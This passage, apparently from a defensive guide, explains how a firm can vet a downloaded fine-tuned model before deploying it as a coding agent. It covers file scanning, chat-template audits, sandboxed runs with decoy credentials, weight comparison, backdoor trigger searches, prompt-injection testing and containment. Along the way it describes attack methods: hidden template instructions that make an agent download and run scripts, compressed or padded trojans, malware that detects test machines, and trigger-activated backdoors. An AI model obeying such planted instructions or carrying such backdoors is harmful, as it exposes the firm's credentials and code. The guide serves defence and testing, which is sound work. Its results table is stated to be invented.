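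Ordinary antivirus software does not reliably detect trojans in model files. One of the Mir2k files had about half a megabyte of filler after the trojan, so a scanner that read only the last few kilobytes would have missed it. Düzgün found that the attacker had compressed the trojan in the other file, which removed the byte patterns that antivirus programs look for.

Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing AI applications, offers an open scanner, ModelAudit, that covers more than 40 file formats, including pickle and GGUF. It suits a firm that downloads many kinds of model.

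The firm should read the chat template in its own copy of the files, not the one shown on the website. Pillar Security (2025) found that an attacker can make a repository page display a clean template while the download contains a different one. Pillar reported this to Hugging Face and to LM Studio, which makes a program for running local models. Both replied that they didn't class it as a flaw in their platforms, so users have to check the template themselves.

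Pillar Security advises looking for unexpected conditions in the chat template. Legitimate templates also contain many conditions, but most depend on who wrote a message or whether the model has tools. A condition that depends on the words in a user's message is much more suspicious, although some legitimate templates search messages for a command that switches reasoning on or off. A person therefore has to read whatever a tool flags. The documentation for c4nary, an open template auditor, describes its findings as "review prompts, not verdicts".

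The firm can avoid most of this work by replacing the uploaded template with the original developer's before starting the model. It should also update the software that loads the model. JFrog knows of only one public case in which a GGUF template could run code during loading, and that case requires a version of the llama-cpp-python library older than 0.2.72. The Transformers flaw disclosed in June 2026 is another reason to update.

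After these checks, the firm can be fairly confident that the package contains no known kind of malware and no hidden instruction. But the checks don't test the weights, and even the clean copy that gguf-radar writes keeps the uploader's weights unchanged.

### 4. Run it on an isolated machine

The firm now loads the model for the first time, on a virtual machine that it can delete afterwards. It copies in a real project without the customer data, and adds decoy credentials where developers usually keep real ones. No legitimate task requires these decoys, which might include a cloud access key and a database password, and each raises an alarm if anyone tries to use it.

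The machine has no direct connection to the internet. Its requests go to a separate gateway, which records them and returns harmless dummy pages. Blocking the requests would reveal less. For example, the timdedid templates told an agent to download a script and run it, and an agent that received no script would have nothing to run.

Logging has to run outside the virtual machine, because malware may interfere with anything inside it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* reports that the program behind the fake Privacy Filter looked for four brands of virtual machine and tried to disable two Windows security features. Malware that recognises a test machine may do nothing there. A run with no suspicious activity is therefore weak evidence that there are no hidden programs, so file inspection comes first.

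Testing the agent on ordinary tasks, with no planted instructions, gives better evidence about the model. The firm gives the agent 200 coding tasks and checks the logs for forbidden actions. If the agent uses a decoy credential, the firm should reject the model without looking for the cause, and wipe the machine before logging in to anything from it. If the logs show no forbidden actions, the firm has learned that the agent avoids them on tasks like these. The model may still have a backdoor that none of the 200 tasks triggered.

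### 5. Compare it with the original

The firm runs the original model on the same 200 tasks. Before interpreting the differences, it should check that both models are set up correctly. CAISI checked its setup of GLM-5.2 by reproducing two of the scores that Z.ai had published. CAISI's scores on mathematics tests were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied, so a fine-tune with the wrong settings could easily look like one that somebody had damaged.

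Next, the firm subtracts the original weights from the fine-tune's and checks whether the difference matches the uploader's description. Suppose the description mentions a LoRA adapter of rank 16. Such an adapter changes a weight matrix by the product of two thin matrices:

$$\Delta W = BA, \qquad \text{rank}(\Delta W) \le 16$$

If the firm breaks the difference into its simple parts, at most 16 of them should be larger than rounding error. A seventeenth large part, or a change in a matrix that the adapter wasn't supposed to touch, means the description is incomplete. The uploader may have an innocent explanation, such as a second round of training, and the firm can ask. If a suitable lens exists for the original model, the method Petrowitsch and colleagues tested can also translate the largest changes into words.

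All of this requires full-precision weights. Quantization slightly changes nearly every weight, so the comparison is much less informative if the uploader publishes only a 4-bit file.

If the difference between the fine-tune and the original matches the fine-tune's description, the fine-tune probably contains no crude edit. However, a backdoor that the uploader trained in through the same adapter would also match the description, and the comparison can't reveal a backdoor that was already in the original.

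### 6. Try likely triggers

Microsoft's scanner is suitable for finding short, fixed triggers that produce a fixed response. Microsoft recommends it as only one component of a defence. It may miss triggers that somebody inserted to mark a model as their own, and Microsoft hasn't tested the method on models that process images or sound. *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain*, from the previous edition of OWASP's list of risks, describes tests for tampering as "emerging techniques".

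The firm also tries triggers that an attacker might plausibly choose. It draws up 60 candidates:

| Kind of candidate | Number |
|---|---|
| The firm's own names, products and web domains | 12 |
| Names of its customers | 12 |
| Dates and recent events | 10 |
| Topics, such as payments or a political dispute | 10 |
| Names of tools and file types | 10 |
| Languages and writing styles | 6 |

If a trigger works in a share $q$ of tasks, the number of runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once is

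$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-q)}$$

For a trigger that works 10% of the time, this gives 29 runs. Rounded up to 30 for each of the 60 candidates, the total is 1,800. If each run takes two minutes and the server handles ten at once, all of them take six hours.

The firm can save time by putting five candidates into each task, which cuts the total to 360 runs, and testing them separately only if a group changes the model's behavior. The names can go into file paths, comments and old messages, where several might naturally appear together. Grouping also tests for some backdoors that need two words at once, like those that Zhang and Pei built. But only 120 of the 1,770 possible pairs would share a group, and a crowded prompt might fail to activate a backdoor that a simpler prompt would.

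This calculation works for actions that should almost never happen, such as using a decoy password. It doesn't work for security flaws, because every model writes some. To find out whether a name makes flaws more common, the firm has to compare hundreds of programs written with and without the name. This is practical for only a few names, so the firm chooses to test its own. If it tested all 60 at the usual 5% significance level, it should expect about three false alarms, and would need to repeat those tests on new tasks.

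A clean result gives reasonable confidence that any given candidate phrase works in fewer than a tenth of tasks, but no assurance about phrases that aren't on the list.

### 7. Attack the agent through its data

Testers should run the injection tests on the agent exactly as the firm plans to deploy it, with the same instructions, tools and approval settings. They should plant attacks wherever the agent reads text from outside the firm, including bug reports, package documentation, code comments and error messages from third-party software.

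Three maintained open-source tools cover different parts of this testing. Nvidia's garak sends a model large sets of known attacks and flags replies that match known failures. It is a quick first check, but it mostly examines what a model writes, not what an agent does. Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute, runs agents with tools in isolated environments and can score their actions. CAISI used it to rebuild a public test of hacking ability. Microsoft's PyRIT automates attacks that develop over many attempts, with one model rewriting the attack and another judging the result. The deploying firm still has to supply its own scenarios and list of harmful actions.

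The firm runs fixed attacks first because a harder test is unnecessary if the model fails them badly. It picks the attack that works best on practice scenarios and then tests it on new ones, as CAISI does in HijackEval.

The number of new scenarios needed depends on the claim the firm wants to make. The table shows how many independent scenarios it would take to claim with 95% confidence that this attack works less than 1% of the time.

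| Successful attacks | Scenarios needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 5 | 1,049 |

The firm should fix the number of scenarios in advance. If it kept adding more until the total looked good enough, the stated confidence would be too high.

Similar scenarios also count for less. If each of $n$ scenarios belongs to a group of $m$ similar ones, and $\rho$ measures how alike the results within a group are, the set is worth only

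$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent scenarios. Take 30 bug reports, each in ten different wordings, with $\rho = 0.5$. The 300 scenarios are then worth about 55, and no successful attacks would show only that the rate is below about 5%.

Even a true attack success rate of 1% isn't low for an agent that reads whatever customers send, because an attacker can file as many bug reports as they like.

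For the adaptive tests, the firm chooses ten harmful goals and gives an automated attacker 200 attempts at each. It counts how many goals the attacker reaches, not the share of attempts that succeed. Most defences have done badly under adaptive attack, so the firm should expect the attacker to reach some goals. The results help the firm decide what the agent may do. If the attacker reaches none, the firm knows only that this attacker failed in 200 attempts at each goal, and a skilled person might still succeed.

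### 8. Repeat the tests on the build that will run

CAISI tested an 8-bit version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai appeared to serve that version to its own users. The campsite firm plans to run its model at 4 bits. It should make the 4-bit file itself from the full-precision weights it has inspected, so that it doesn't rely on the uploader's packaging. It should then repeat the isolated run, the trigger tests and the injection tests on that file, because rounding the weights can activate one backdoor and disable another.

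Developers need to test again when they change the system, and larger changes need more testing. After replacing the weights, fine-tuning the model further or changing the quantization method, they need to repeat every step from the isolated run onwards. After changing the template or inference program, they need to repeat the trigger and injection tests. When they give the agent a new tool, they need to reconsider what the agent can reach and write injection scenarios for that tool. The server can also check each file's hash at startup and load only files that have been tested.

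### Results and a decision

The figures in this table are invented. "Flawed programs" means the share of 450 programs with a severe security flaw.

| Test | Original, 4-bit | Fine-tune, full precision | Fine-tune, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks completed, of 200 | 118 | 144 | 142 |
| Tasks in which the agent used a decoy credential | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flawed programs, no company named | 17% | 18% | 19% |
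| Flawed programs, firm's name in the prompt | 18% | 18% | 20% |
| Forbidden actions in 360 trigger runs | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Successful fixed injections, of 300 | 2 | 11 | 12 |
| Adaptive goals reached, of 10 | 4 | 7 | 7 |

These results show no sign of a backdoor, and chance could easily explain the small differences in flawed programs. But the fixed attacks hijacked the 4-bit fine-tune 12 times and the original only twice. If the two models were equally resistant, a gap that large would appear only about 1% of the time. The firm can't tell from this test whether the uploader weakened the model's resistance by accident or on purpose, but it doesn't need to know that to decide.

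It should have written its rules before seeing the results. A reasonable set would reject a model in any of these cases:

- the package contains a program or hidden instruction with no honest explanation
- the agent uses a decoy credential or contacts an unknown address during ordinary work
- a candidate trigger causes a forbidden action, and does so again on new tasks
- the firm's name makes severe flaws more common, and a second set of programs confirms it

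The firm would restrict a model that resists prompt injection less well than the original, or one it couldn't fully check. If the full-precision file is missing, for example, the firm can't compare the weights and should record that check as not done rather than passed. The firm would accept a model that did at least as well as the original on every security test, but only with the permissions it had during the tests.

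Under these rules, the fine-tune may edit code and run tests, but it may not read bug reports or outside documentation. If the firm mainly wants an agent to handle bug reports, it should choose the original model, even though the original completed 24 fewer tasks.

The firm should keep some limits whichever model it picks, because the adaptive attacks also succeeded against the original model on four goals. The agent runs on a separate machine with no production passwords, and gets outside packages only from a copy that the firm maintains. Its access token expires quickly and can write only to separate branches of the code. A developer approves every merge, as well as any command that isn't on a short list of allowed ones. 黃 likewise advises turning off any mode that lets an agent run commands without asking.

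The build server is a less obvious route. Many companies' servers automatically build and test each new branch, often with real credentials available. An agent that can edit the build instructions could get at those credentials before a developer reviews its change. The company should configure the server to withhold credentials from the agent's branches.

### Matching the tests to official frameworks

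An auditor or a large customer may want the test results mapped to a published framework. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's AI 100-2 taxonomy, defines the main classes of attack. The 2025 edition has an index that lets a company cite a single attack, according to slides by Vassilev. OWASP's updated Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026) ranks the risks to software that uses language models. MITRE, a US non-profit, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques used to attack AI systems.

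ATLAS changes quickly, so the firm should record which version it used. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* counts 84 techniques in November 2025, up from 66 a month earlier, and mentions more in February 2026. Cunningham (2026), of MITRE, describes a later update that added further techniques and a filter for technique maturity.

| Test | NIST AI 100-2 | OWASP Top 10, 2026 | MITRE ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
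| What the agent can reach | Security of AI agents | LLM03 Excessive Agency | None (ATLAS lists attacks) |
| Publisher and hashes | Supply chain attacks | LLM04 Supply Chain | Publish Poisoned Models (AML.T0058) |
| File inspection | Supply chain attacks | LLM04 Supply Chain | Supply chain compromise, Model (AML.T0010.003) |
| Isolated run | Security of AI agents | LLM02 Sensitive Information Disclosure | AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting (AML.T0098) |
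| Comparison with the original, and trigger tests | Data and model poisoning | LLM05 Data and Model Poisoning | Manipulate AI Model (AML.T0018) |
| Injection tests | Indirect prompt injection | LLM01 Prompt Injection | LLM Prompt Injection (AML.T0051) and AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning (AML.T0099) |

Repeat tests fall under the same entries as the original tests. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an appendix to OWASP's list matches its risks to nine other frameworks, including ATLAS. The nine include two other NIST documents but not AI 100-2, so a company has to match the risks to AI 100-2 itself. OWASP also publishes a separate list for agents, and both lists apply to a coding agent.

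These frameworks help a firm notice attacks it forgot to test for. They are less useful as proof of safety because their entries are broad. For example, the ATLAS technique *Manipulate AI Model*, as MITRE D3FEND defines it, includes altered weights, an altered architecture and malware that runs when the model loads. A firm that had scanned only for malware could truthfully claim to have tested for this technique.

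### Containment or detection

The 2026 OWASP list advises developers to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled," in a passage quoted by Invicti. It recommends instead building the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when an attack succeeds.

The main argument for this view is that people have to anticipate an attack to build a detector for it, but not to restrict what an agent can do. An agent with no route to an outside server can't send a password there, whether the instruction came from a template, the weights or a customer's bug report. The same restriction would work against a backdoor that is mathematically impossible to detect, and it works on the first day, while the firm's trigger tests cover only 60 guessed triggers.

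OWASP's incident data provide some support for containment. Its risk ranking gives three-quarters of the weight to a vote among practitioners and one-quarter to 7,714 recorded incidents. Excessive Agency, the risk that containment addresses most directly, rose from sixth place to third. Michael Bargury of Zenity says in OWASP's announcement that the vote and the data agree most clearly on this risk, and that companies should start by containing "what a fooled agent can reach". Zenity sells security products for agents, so he has an interest in that conclusion, but the ranking doesn't depend on him.

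The data are much less helpful on prompt injection, which ranks first because of the vote and would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP says few clean cases reach public databases because companies fight injection hard. That may be true, but the count would also be low if victims rarely noticed attacks, or if databases of software flaws left out attacks on one company's agent. We therefore can't conclude from the low count that existing defences work.

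Microsoft recommends defence in depth, which combines a secure supply chain, testing before deployment and monitoring afterwards. Relying on containment is a particular problem for a coding agent because its code is supposed to leave the isolated machine. Once a developer merges the code, it runs on the firm's live servers with access to customers' data. A subtle flaw can do damage there even if the agent never exceeded its permissions. Fogel and colleagues' attack on OpenHands worked this way.

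Part of the testing is to check the code the model writes, as well as the model itself. A security scanner and a careful reviewer can catch a flaw whether it came from a backdoor, a prompt injection or an ordinary mistake. They will miss some flaws, so it is also worth comparing the code the model writes with and without the firm's name in the prompt.

Containment also makes an agent less useful. If an agent can't read bug reports, for example, its users will press for wider access. Injection tests give the firm some evidence for deciding how much access to allow.

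Detection tasks also vary widely in how long they take. Reading a chat template takes minutes and would have exposed both of the campaigns that Düzgün found, so it should come first. After that, the campsite firm would do better to spend its next day on permissions than on hunting for triggers. The priority changes when the model's output could itself do harm, as with code, translations or advice that people will act on. Restricting the agent's tools does little in those cases, so comparing its answers with the original model's deserves more of the time.
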